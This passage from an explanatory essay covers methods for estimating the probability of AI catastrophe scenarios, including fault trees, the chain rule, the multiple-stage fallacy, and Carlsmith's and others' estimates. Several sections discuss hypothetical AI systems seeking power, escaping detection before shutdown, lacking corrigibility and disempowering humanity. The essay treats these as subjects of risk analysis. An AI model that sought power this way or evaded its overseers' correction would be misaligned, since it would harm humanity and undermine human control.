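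Barrett and Baum put no numbers on the tree because they thought many of the values were too uncertain. They added boxes for decisions that could prevent a condition, such as setting up boards to review risky research. These boxes are the most useful part of a tree without numbers, because preventing any one of the six conditions prevents this kind of catastrophe.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, go further by asking assessors for estimates. An assessor picks a feature of an AI system, such as a capability, and traces how it could lead to harm in society, working forward with event trees and backward with fault trees. The assessor then applies the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the steps before it. In a simplified example, these are the chance that a capability exists, the chance that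 someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

Test results can support a single factor. For example, if testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, that is partial evidence about the step where a user gets past it. The assessor still has to judge how closely the test resembled real use.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands instead of exact probabilities. The most likely of their nine bands runs from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, and the least likely covers anything below 1 in a trillion. Bands avoid false precision, but errors still multiply along a chain. Being off by a factor of ten on each of three links could put the combined probability off by a factor of a thousand.

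The method is better for raising alarms than for estimating how likely a story is, because it favors the highest estimates. When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they carry forward the highest estimate. The summary for each group of features also reports the highest risk found, so that milder results don't dilute it. A safety team may want to err toward overestimating risk, but doing so at every link would make a long chain look much too probable.

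The method also fits the start of the running example, the economic crisis, better than the end, the world war. Its six standard categories of damage to society include "economic system unraveling" but not war, though users can add their own. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that judgments about how harm spreads through society are especially subjective, and that different teams may get different results.

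### Keeping the storyteller away from the numbers

People who explain how an outcome could happen tend to become more confident that it will, so the author of a scenario is a poor choice to estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing the work. Their model is a US government program that sends insurers a detailed description of an imaginary terrorist attack and asks what it would cost them. In their version, each round goes as follows:

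1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how probable it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for real events.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a revised figure for the risk.
5. The agency publishes the story and the figures.
6. The agency writes a new story, and the process repeats.

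They support this with a mathematical model. Suppose a catastrophe that has never happened would occur λ times a year on average and cost ξ each time, for an expected loss of λξ a year. An analyst who doesn't work through imaginary catastrophes still notices this one with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

A catastrophe that would happen once a century and cost $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If π is 0.3, the analyst misses an average of $7 billion of that loss each year.

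The result depends on the underwriters getting the probability right and on their errors about damage averaging out to zero. The experiments with floods and forecasters suggest that a vivid story could push the estimates too high. Carpenter and colleagues consider this, and argue that underwriters who didn't help write the story can approach it skeptically and give it a low probability. This is plausible, but they assume the writers and underwriters are independent and don't test whether separating them improves the estimates.

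Their process also calls for rich detail, which the rewriting procedure removes. An underwriter can't estimate the damage from an attack without knowing where it happens, but the probability of an attack on one street corner on one Tuesday morning is close to zero. It makes sense to estimate damage from the detailed story and probability from the stripped-down claims.

Carpenter and colleagues list other weaknesses, including writers' tendency to favor dramatic events or events like those they have already imagined. Their basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, although they note that one can set off another. They think the model can be adapted, and it would have to be for the running example, because the whole story is about one disaster causing the next.

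### A score is not a probability

Some methods produce numbers that are easy to mistake for probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a score for each pathway to catastrophe, based on factors such as an AI's autonomy and the weakness of safeguards. One illustrative formula always gives a value between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.5 means only that the weighted inputs add up to zero, not that there is a 50% chance of catastrophe. Nobody has compared the scores with how often catastrophes occur, so converting them into probabilities would require a separate model and evidence to support it.

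The paper handles probability separately, and includes a term that chain stories tend to leave out:

P(final outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(final outcome | catastrophe) + P(final outcome without the catastrophe).

In the paper, the last term covers cases such as people gradually and permanently losing control over their future without a sudden disaster. In the running example, it would cover a world war that starts without an AI-caused economic crisis.

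### When a chain is the wrong shape

The trees above assume that each event leads to the next. Kasirzadeh wrote the 2040 scenario of blackouts and riots to illustrate a different pattern, the *accumulative hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a modest shock triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. A *decisive* catastrophe, by contrast, has a single cause, such as a superintelligence with harmful goals.

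Kasirzadeh treats the economy, politics and the military as connected systems in which effects can influence their own causes. When a government increases surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. A tree can't show this loop because its branches never rejoin.

Treating such a story as a chain of specific events can make the danger look too small. An assessor who estimates only the chance of the 2040 scenario's cyberattack will get a low number, but if society is already fragile, a bank failure or a disputed election might have the same effect. The danger depends mainly on how fragile society has become.

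So the assessor should draw a loop diagram instead, with a box for each condition that can rise or fall and arrows for the effects of one on another. One loop for the running example might be:

job losses → lower tax revenue → cuts to public services → distrust of government → trade barriers → more job losses

A list of shocks, any of which might start the collapse, goes beside the loops. The claims to check are then about levels and dates, such as the unemployment rate in 2030. If society is becoming more fragile, shocks of similar size should also do more damage over time or take longer to recover from.

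If several paths share a cause but there are no loops, a *Bayesian network* is enough. This diagram gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend it for overlapping paths. A story with loops needs a simulation that recalculates every level at each time step, which Kasirzadeh proposes as future work.

One objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the world really is this complicated, and that we should monitor it for early signs of instability. This is a good argument for monitoring, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the dangerous thresholds lie. Without them the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, since every quiet year is compatible with a slow weakening that nobody has noticed. Anyone who tells an accumulative story should therefore say how much weakening would be dangerous and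 when they expect society to reach that point.

### When a long chain is a fair argument

People often dismiss a long chain as a *slippery slope*, an argument that one step will lead through others to disaster. Many textbooks list this as a fallacy, but Walton (1992), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, says such an argument can be reasonable, depending on how well its steps are supported. To test one, Walton asks which steps the speaker has given, which are missing, and which link is weakest.

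In later work, Walton makes loss of control part of the definition: somewhere along the slope, the people involved pass a point after which they can no longer stop. This standard is hard to meet for the second link of the running example, because a government in an economic crisis can still decide against war. Anyone who argues that a slump will end in war has to explain what takes that choice away, or why leaders would choose war anyway. Loss of control is easier to defend for the third link, since governments already at war have less time to think and may fear that waiting will let the enemy strike first.

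Volokh (2003), a law professor, sets a weaker standard in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, requiring only that one decision make a later, unwelcome decision substantially more likely. Cameras that a city installs to deter street crime make it cheaper to add face recognition later, even if nobody planned to. Volokh advises looking for mechanisms of this kind instead of accepting or rejecting slippery slope arguments in general. By this standard, it is fair to argue that an economic crisis would make war more likely, and to count that increase in likelihood as the added risk. Showing that each link *might* happen does not justify concluding that the war *will*.

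Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument*, treat the strength of slippery slope arguments as depending on how probable the bad outcome is and how bad it would be. Both are good reasons to act, but only the probability bears on whether the story will come true. A one-in-a-thousand chance of world war deserves attention because the war would be so terrible, but its severity doesn't make it more likely.

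Their three experiments also point to a mechanism behind some slippery slopes. When people accept a borderline case as belonging to a category, they become more willing to accept similar cases. A government that treats seizing a foreign debtor's ships as ordinary debt collection may later find it easier to see a naval blockade that way. A stock market crash and an invasion don't resemble each other like this, so a story that goes from one to the other needs a different mechanism.

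## Estimating each link given the ones before it

After breaking the story into a list of claims, the assessor can estimate the probability of each one in order, assuming that all the earlier ones have come true.

Earlier events change the probability of later ones in two ways. They can help cause the later events, as when a slump makes a government desperate. They are also evidence about what the world was already like. If a crisis has led to a war, the ministers and mediators who might have prevented it have failed, so they were probably weaker than they looked and may well fail again. People usually account for the causal effect but tend to forget the evidence because it isn't in the story.

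A puzzle about a burglar shows how much the evidence from earlier steps can matter. A safe has ten locks, and the burglar has a 90% chance of picking each one. Multiplying gives a 35% chance of opening all ten, but people apparently tend to guess much higher. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) argues that anyone who had watched a real burglar open nine locks would think him very skilled and expect him to open the tenth. Suppose four burglars in five can open any lock, and the rest have an even chance with each one. The average chance per lock is still 90%, but a burglar picked at random has an 80% chance of opening the safe. Van Gelder offers the testable conjecture that people guess high because of their experience with real skills.

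### The six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. He got this figure by assuming that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, as an excerpt in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) shows. Multiplying six halves gives 1/64, or 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

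Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate the *multiple-stage fallacy*, the mistake of splitting an event into many stages and giving each too low a probability, which makes the total far too low. A candidate who reaches the sixth stage has already survived five, so he must be much stronger than he looked in August 2015. If Silver had kept the first stage at 50% but raised the others to 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the total would have been 13%, about eight times higher.

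Silver did have a reason to expect trouble late in the race, because he thought the Republican Party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating Trump if he got that far. That is also a conditional judgment, and it lowers the estimate. Success at one stage can show that a candidate is strong and also make his opponents fight harder, so the forecaster has to weigh both effects.

One surprising result doesn't prove the forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. Silver made a similar point in May 2016, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, but he still called his early forecasts overconfident. His explanation differed from Yudkowsky's. He said he had relied on educated guesses instead of a statistical model, and history offered too few similar candidates to justify such a low number.

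Silver suggested that 10–12% would have been a better starting estimate. This roughly matches a standard calculation based on six to eight earlier candidates who all lost. If a forecaster starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then sees *n* candidates all fail, the next one's chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight. To get 12% from six equal stages, Silver would have needed about 70% for each. Few readers would have objected to 50% instead of 70% at any single stage, but over six stages the difference cut the total by a factor of more than seven.

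In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016), who also forecasts elections, doubted that Silver would have published the new figure if Trump had lost. Wang thought it was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment and low enough to keep Silver's credibility. The polls had pointed to Trump for a long time, so Silver could have done better by ignoring the stages and looking at direct evidence about the outcome. No poll measures how close the world is to a world war, so someone assessing the running example needs stages more than Silver did.

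### Three ways to get a number that is too low

Yudkowsky's diagnosis has three parts, which Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes and answers.

1. People multiply the wrong probabilities. They judge a late stage as things look today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has gone through. Even people who know this rarely change their minds enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is much less persuasive than watching him do it.
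2. People treat every stage on the list as necessary, although the event might happen without some of them.
3. People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Skeptics who want a low answer will be tempted to add more stages.

The second mistake affects only the estimate for the final event, while the other two also make the estimate for the exact path too low.

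The preference for middling numbers distorts the final estimate more than most people expect. Suppose a traveler is 90% sure of reaching her hotel tonight. A friend lists 24 things that all have to go right, from the taxi to the room key, and she gives each a 95% chance. Multiplied together, these come to only 29%. To match her first answer, the 24 numbers would have to average about 99.6%, and few people are comfortable giving a number that high even once.

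The same habit can also exaggerate a danger. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, given that it has survived until then. For a year like 2093, which nobody knows much about, 99% sounds reasonable. But a hundred years at 99% each imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. Whether the error understates or overstates the danger depends on whether the stages are steps toward disaster or periods that people must survive.

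### A hidden common cause

A *common cause* is a condition that makes several links more likely at once. Ignoring one can greatly lower the estimate for the whole story, even if each link's probability looks sensible by itself.

Suppose a story has four links and the world is in one of two conditions. With probability 0.2 it is fragile, perhaps because governments distrust each other and banks are weak, and each link has a probability of 0.7. With probability 0.8 it is stable, and each link has a probability of 0.1. Nobody knows which kind of world this is. An assessor who looks at any one link alone should therefore give it a probability of

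0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22.

Treating the four links as independent means multiplying four of these together, which gives 0.23%. But the world doesn't get a fresh chance to be stable at each link. If it is fragile at the first link, it is fragile at all of them. The correct method is to calculate the chain's probability in each kind of world and then combine the results:

0.2 × 0.7⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.048.

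The true figure is 4.8%, about twenty times higher. The table shows how the assessor's view should change as each successive link holds.

| Links that have held so far | Chance that the world is fragile | Chance that the next link holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 22% |
| One | 64% | 48% |
| Two | 92% | 65% |
| Three | 99% | 69% |

Multiplying the unrounded values in the last column gives 4.8% again, so an assessor who updates fully at every link doesn't need a separate correction for the common cause. Few people can do that in their heads, though. It is usually easier to name the condition, estimate the chain's probability with and without it, and then decide how likely the condition is.

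The error grows quickly with the number of links. The independent estimate would be between six and seven times too low with three links, as in the running example, and about 21,000 times too low with ten.

It shrinks if the two kinds of world are more alike. If each link had a probability of 0.4 in the fragile world and 0.175 in the stable one, the average would still be 0.22, but the correct total would be 0.6%, only two and a half times the independent estimate. Anyone who says that a chain is more likely than it looks because "everything is connected" should say how much more likely each link would be in the bad condition.

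The 4.8% is also an average of two risks, 24% in the fragile world and 0.01% in the stable one. The assessor would learn far more from finding out which world this is than from refining the estimate for any one link.

Earlier links can also lower the probability of a later one. If a slump left governments too poor to pay for a long war, the third link would be less likely after the first two than it is today, and multiplying today's probabilities would overestimate the probability of the whole story.

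### The case for multiplying anyway

These problems come from the numbers people put into the chain rule. The rule itself is a theorem, and it gives the right answer for any number of links if each conditional probability is right. Someone who thinks a total is too low should be able to name a link whose probability is too low. If they can't, they may be thinking of other routes to the same end, in which case the total for this route doesn't need to change.

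Kaufman had a personal reason to defend the method, because Yudkowsky had called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance of success for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap computers. He also denied being a motivated skeptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high a probability would persuade him to sign up.

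He conceded that conditioning on surprising events is hard and that his first version had needed work. It had so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure. Anyone who adds "something else stops it" to every link of a chain could make the same mistake.

He argues more broadly that businesses use the method all the time. A company estimates what share of visitors get through each step toward a purchase, multiplies the shares, and gets a much better forecast than it would by guessing the total. This is a fair point, but the company can count how many visitors reach each step, and there are no similar counts of AI-caused crises that led to wars. He also points out that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of the method failing, which is too few to show that it usually does, and one of them was about cryonics, where nobody knows the right answer yet.

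Refusing to split a claim can also mislead. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. A reader who hears only that "AI could cause a world war" may not notice that the running example requires a crisis, a war caused by that crisis, and great powers that choose to join the war. The forecasters in Istanbul who judged the scenario of a Soviet invasion of Poland made the opposite mistake to Silver's.

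A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance of AI disempowering or killing everyone because its goals conflict with humanity's. He multiplied five probabilities:

- 90% that people build superintelligent AI agents
- 30% that ordinary training fails to give them safe goals
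- 30% that more sophisticated methods fail too
- 40% that people don't catch the AI misbehaving and shut it down in time
- 80% that the AI is then able to defeat humanity

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by conditioning each stage on the ones before. Harms replied that saying so doesn't make it true. He objected especially to the blogger's "outside view" of each step, which relied on a general sense that the step was uncertain. To estimate a conditional probability, the assessor has to think about the particular kind of world in which the earlier steps have happened.

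The objection is strongest for the fourth number. If ordinary training and every better method have failed, the problem may be much harder than researchers expected, or AI companies may be careless. Either would also make it harder to catch a dangerous AI in time. Raising the three middle numbers to 50% would increase the total from 2.6% to 9%. The blogger's optimism therefore depends on how much more likely he thinks one failure makes the next, though this doesn't show that 9% is right.

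The remedy is to allow very high and very low probabilities when the evidence supports them, and to ask what the links have in common. Giving up multiplication would not solve any of these problems. People who list many separate routes to disaster need the same care. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that small overestimates for each route can make the total too high.

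### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he made his estimate of about 5%, so his argument is a good test of whether being careful is enough to avoid it. The table simplifies his premises. "Such systems" are AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
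|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
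| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

His comments show that he estimates each premise by assuming the earlier ones are true. He says the second and third premises make the fourth much more likely, because they describe a world where people are probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. On the fifth, he reasons that a world that has already suffered $1 trillion of damage from such systems is in serious trouble. But he notes that this is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is a long way from humanity losing control of its future. He expects warning signs and strong efforts to correct the problem, so he gives the fifth premise a probability of only 40%.

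Carlsmith also doubted his estimate because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions usually turn out wrong. But he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. He also worried that he talked about AI mostly with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it.

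His later move to more than 10% could have come from modest changes to several estimates. Raising each of the first five numbers by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, doubles the total. This is one reason to treat the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate from a six-step argument as small.

#### Fewer premises

To test whether the number of premises affected the result, Carlsmith restated the argument with three. He gave a 65% chance that the systems would be possible and affordable, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% that the dangerous ones would disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product was again about 5%. He also reworded the premises so that each described a way for things to go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

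The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, and he admitted he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the longer one.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reviewer, Nate Soares, gave the three premises of the short version 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. He said even these figures seemed a bit too low, probably because he hadn't fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. His total was about 17 times Carlsmith's, and because both used the same three premises, the way they split the argument can't explain the gap.

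Splitting the estimate into steps shows where Soares and Carlsmith disagree, which their totals alone would not. Soares's first number is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, his second is 2.7 times and his third is nearly 5 times. They disagree most over whether dangerous systems, once they exist, would disempower humanity.

#### What the reviewers' numbers have in common

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, published a dozen reviews of his report. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. Across reviewers, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs that the six premises make.

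This suggests general beliefs shaped several answers at once. Someone who thinks technology often advances in sudden jumps may expect AI to be hard to make safe and to overpower humanity quickly. Someone who thinks companies usually put profit before caution will expect them to both build and use dangerous systems.

If those premises started coming true, people should give more weight to the other high estimates from reviewers who had expected them. Suppose one reviewer gives each of the six premises 90%, another gives each 30%, and a reader thinks the two are equally likely to be right. Averaging the two numbers for each premise gives 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. But multiplying each reviewer's own numbers first gives 53% for one and less than 0.1% for the other, and the average of those is about 27%. The reviewers' outlooks play the same role here as the fragile and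 stable worlds did.

The correlations are weak evidence, because there were few reviewers and the 15 pairs overlap. They also show how the reviewers' beliefs go together, which may differ from how events go together in the world. Some reviewers may just have been more pessimistic than others. When combining several people's estimates, it is better to multiply each person's numbers first and then average the products.

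### Ten factors and an estimate below 1%

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used a longer chain to argue that a great change was unlikely to come soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance of "transformative AGI", or artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They wrote for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Their own answer was 0.4%, from ten factors:

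| Factor | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms. | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans. | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human. | 16% |
| They invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale. | 60% |
| They massively increase production of chips and power. | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress. | 70% |
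| AI doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising people to slow down. | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress. | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it. | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it. | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the main objection themselves: "Any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds." They say they haven't neglected other routes, because their steps are general enough to cover almost any way of building transformative AGI. They also say they haven't forgotten to condition, because many of their numbers depend on the earlier steps. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today in a world on its way to transformative AGI. They also expect a higher risk of war in that world, because a country that sees a rival about to gain such a technology may attack.

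This is a serious defense, and their adjustments go in both directions, which is unusual. But it doesn't address the third part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis, the tendency to choose middling probabilities. Six of their ten probabilities lie between 40% and 70%. Although they explain each choice, a small bias in the same direction would still compound when the ten are multiplied.

The order of the factors causes another problem. In their table, each probability assumes that the earlier factors have come true. If people have already built the algorithms, the robots, the chips and the power plants, no war or depression stopped them. The last five factors should therefore be close to 100%, reduced only by the chance of a late disaster that keeps the finished technology out of use. The lower figures make sense only if the earlier ones assume a world without such disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit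 that a different order might suit some factors better, but say that this matters more for their estimates for 2100 than for 2043. Together, the last five factors lower the total from 1.1% to 0.4%. Correcting the order would undo much of that reduction, but the total would still be only about 1%.

The depression factor shows how easy it is to use an unconditional probability by mistake. Its 5% risk comes from assuming one depression every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that a depression delays AGI past 2043. But this factor comes last in the table, so it should be conditional on no war or pandemic having derailed progress, and wars and pandemics are two likely causes of a depression. The mistake has a tiny effect on this total, but it could matter a lot in a story about economic crisis and war.

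#### How the factors look in late 2026

AI progress since 2023 is most relevant to the first three factors. By December 2026, AI agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. These achievements make the 60% estimate for the algorithms look low. They are weaker evidence about whether AI can learn any new job faster than a person can, although AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which should help with that too.

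Running costs are the most important case because 16% is the lowest number in the table. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would become at most about 100 times better within 15 years. If AGI needed as much computation as a brain, it would then still be about 1,000 times too expensive. They allowed that it might need far less. Since then, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen steeply, and better algorithms account for much of the fall, so software may close more of the gap than they expected. But these are the costs of answering test questions, and replacing a worker could still be expensive.

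The physical factors have changed less. Robots have improved but can't yet do most manual work cheaply. Companies would still have to expand chip production enormously, although they are building quickly.

If these developments justified raising the first three factors to 95%, 80% and 50% (figures chosen only to show the arithmetic), and the other seven stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4% to 4%. Setting the last five factors to 100% as well, for the reason given above, would bring it to about 10%, the low end of the judges' range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that they would find it difficult to get above 10%. That was a reasonable challenge in 2023, but reaching about 10% now requires changing three factors that recent progress has already affected and reading five others more carefully.

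### Three checks on a set of estimates

Suppose an assessor has given each link of the running example a probability of 10%, which gives the whole chain a probability of 0.1%. A few quick checks can show whether those numbers fit the assessor's other beliefs. All the figures below are invented.

The assessor can check the estimates by merging the last two links and asking how likely it is that a severe AI-caused crisis would lead to a world war. The original estimates imply 1%. If the direct answer is 4%, at least one of those figures is wrong. Perhaps the assessor gave the third link the probability of an ordinary war spreading, or perhaps a vivid picture of the final war inflated the direct answer. Looking for the reason is better than averaging the two figures. The check works best when the direct answer comes from a second person who hasn't seen the original estimates, since anyone who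 has will be tempted to make the answers agree.

**Work backward.** The chain rule gives the same result in any order, so the assessor can start from the end:

1. How likely is a world war by the end of 2035, from any cause? Say 4%.
2. If there is one, how likely is it to have grown out of a war that an economic crisis caused? Say 25%.
3. If it did, how likely is it that AI caused the crisis? Say 50%.

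Multiplying these gives 0.5%, five times the original total. Working backward makes the assessor think about rival causes, which are easy to ignore when working forward. It can also lower the estimate, since an assessor who thinks AI would cause only one such crisis in twenty would get 0.05%.

Before estimating a link, the assessor should write a few sentences about a world where the earlier links have happened. For the third link, the description should cover who tried to stop the crisis from turning into a war and why they failed. Describing only one such world could inflate the estimate, so the assessor should describe two. In one, governments were already hostile and badly run, and the war surprised nobody. In the other, governments were mostly competent and an unlucky incident started the fighting.

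Suppose the war has a 30% chance of becoming a world war in the first case and 5% in the second. Hostile governments are more likely to let a crisis turn into a war, so once war has begun, the assessor might give the first case a probability of 70%. The probability of the third link is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5%, or 22.5%, more than twice the original 10%.

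## Counting other routes to the same end, and plans that can be retried

A low probability for the running example doesn't make world war unlikely, because other paths lead there too. And when somebody is working toward an outcome, they may try again after a failed attempt.

### Adding up the routes

Routes are easiest to combine when they are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that at most one of them can happen. Their probabilities then add up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula of this kind for the chance of an AI catastrophe:

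p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, people are safe only if the AI is both well aligned with their interests and *corrigible*, meaning that they can still correct it. The chance that it fails one of these tests is p₃, and p₄ is the chance that it fails the other after passing that one, so the second route has a chance of (1 − p₃)p₄ after a takeover. If the four numbers are 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the two routes have overall probabilities of 12% and 5.6%, which add up to 17.6%. Leaving out the factor (1 − p₃) would give 20%, because it would double-count cases where the AI fails both tests.

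Many routes overlap. A slump and an arms race might push the same two governments into the same war. For two overlapping routes,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If the chance of war by the slump route is 2%, by the arms race route 3%, and by both together 1%, the chance of war by at least one of them is 4%.

The overlap matters more as the numbers grow. Four routes at 30% each add up to 120%, which can't be a probability. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 76%. If they always happen together, it is 30%. This chance can never be lower than the probability of the most likely route or higher than the sum of the routes' probabilities.

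Ignoring a common cause therefore makes the total too high for a list of routes, but too low for a chain. If the four links in the earlier example of fragile and stable worlds were separate routes, treating them as independent would give a 63% chance of at least one happening, when the correct figure is 47%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not combine its pathways for this reason. Competition can weaken safeguards and misuse can involve autonomous systems, so one disaster might belong to several pathways.

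### Routes to world war without a slump

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build the most advanced AI could by itself lead to war. An economic crisis plays no part in their argument.

Automating armed forces adds to the danger by giving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government might even let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

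AI could also misread military movements. Suppose one country gathers troops for an exercise and its neighbor's AI system reports that an attack is coming. An experienced officer might doubt the report for reasons the system misses. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI may overlook things people grasp intuitively, that adversaries can manipulate it, and that officials may rely on it too heavily. This route to war could take days, while the running example needs a slump to develop first.

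AI could also lead to war by shifting the balance of power or making it harder to judge. A government can't count its rival's AI capability the way it counts planes and missiles. Both sides might expect to win a war, or one might decide to fight before the other pulls ahead. Some analysts fear that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that a first strike would leave the rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent this even if the AI were superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire.

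None of these mechanisms has a probability attached. Rendall and colleagues also describe ways AI could make war less likely, such as monitoring arms control agreements and reducing misunderstandings. They add that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An assessor therefore needs to estimate AI's net effect on the risk of war. The routes also overlap with the running example, since a race could speed up the automation that causes the slump.

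A policy that blocks one route to catastrophe can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced AI to governments and trusted groups, which might prevent some disasters but could make it easier for a few people to concentrate power. Anyone who lowers the estimate for one route because of a policy should also check how that policy affects the others.

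### Missing branches

Listing routes is hard because people rarely notice what a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the numbers.

One group of 93 people saw a full tree with six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Two smaller groups of students saw only three of the named causes, plus "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

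The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", but that branch grew much less than it should have. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did only a little better.

| Who saw the short tree | Causes left out | "All other problems" should have been | It was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
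| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The "should have been" column comes from estimates by people who saw the full tree, so the experiment shows inconsistency between groups, not how often cars actually fail for each reason. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought cars failed to start less often overall. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people judged that cause to be more important.

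*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect the last branch. They may fail to think of causes they can't see. They may have a good reason, such as trusting whoever drew the diagram to include every major cause. Or they may be unsure which causes belong under which heading. Failing to think of unseen causes turned out to be a broad problem, and unclear headings made it worse. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

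In the fault tree for the running example, the branch "world war by any other path" is the equivalent of "all other problems". An assessor who estimates that branch directly will probably go too low. A better method is to name several of the other paths, estimate the probability of each, and then add some probability for paths that nobody has thought of.

### Soares's long list, and the same mistake in reverse

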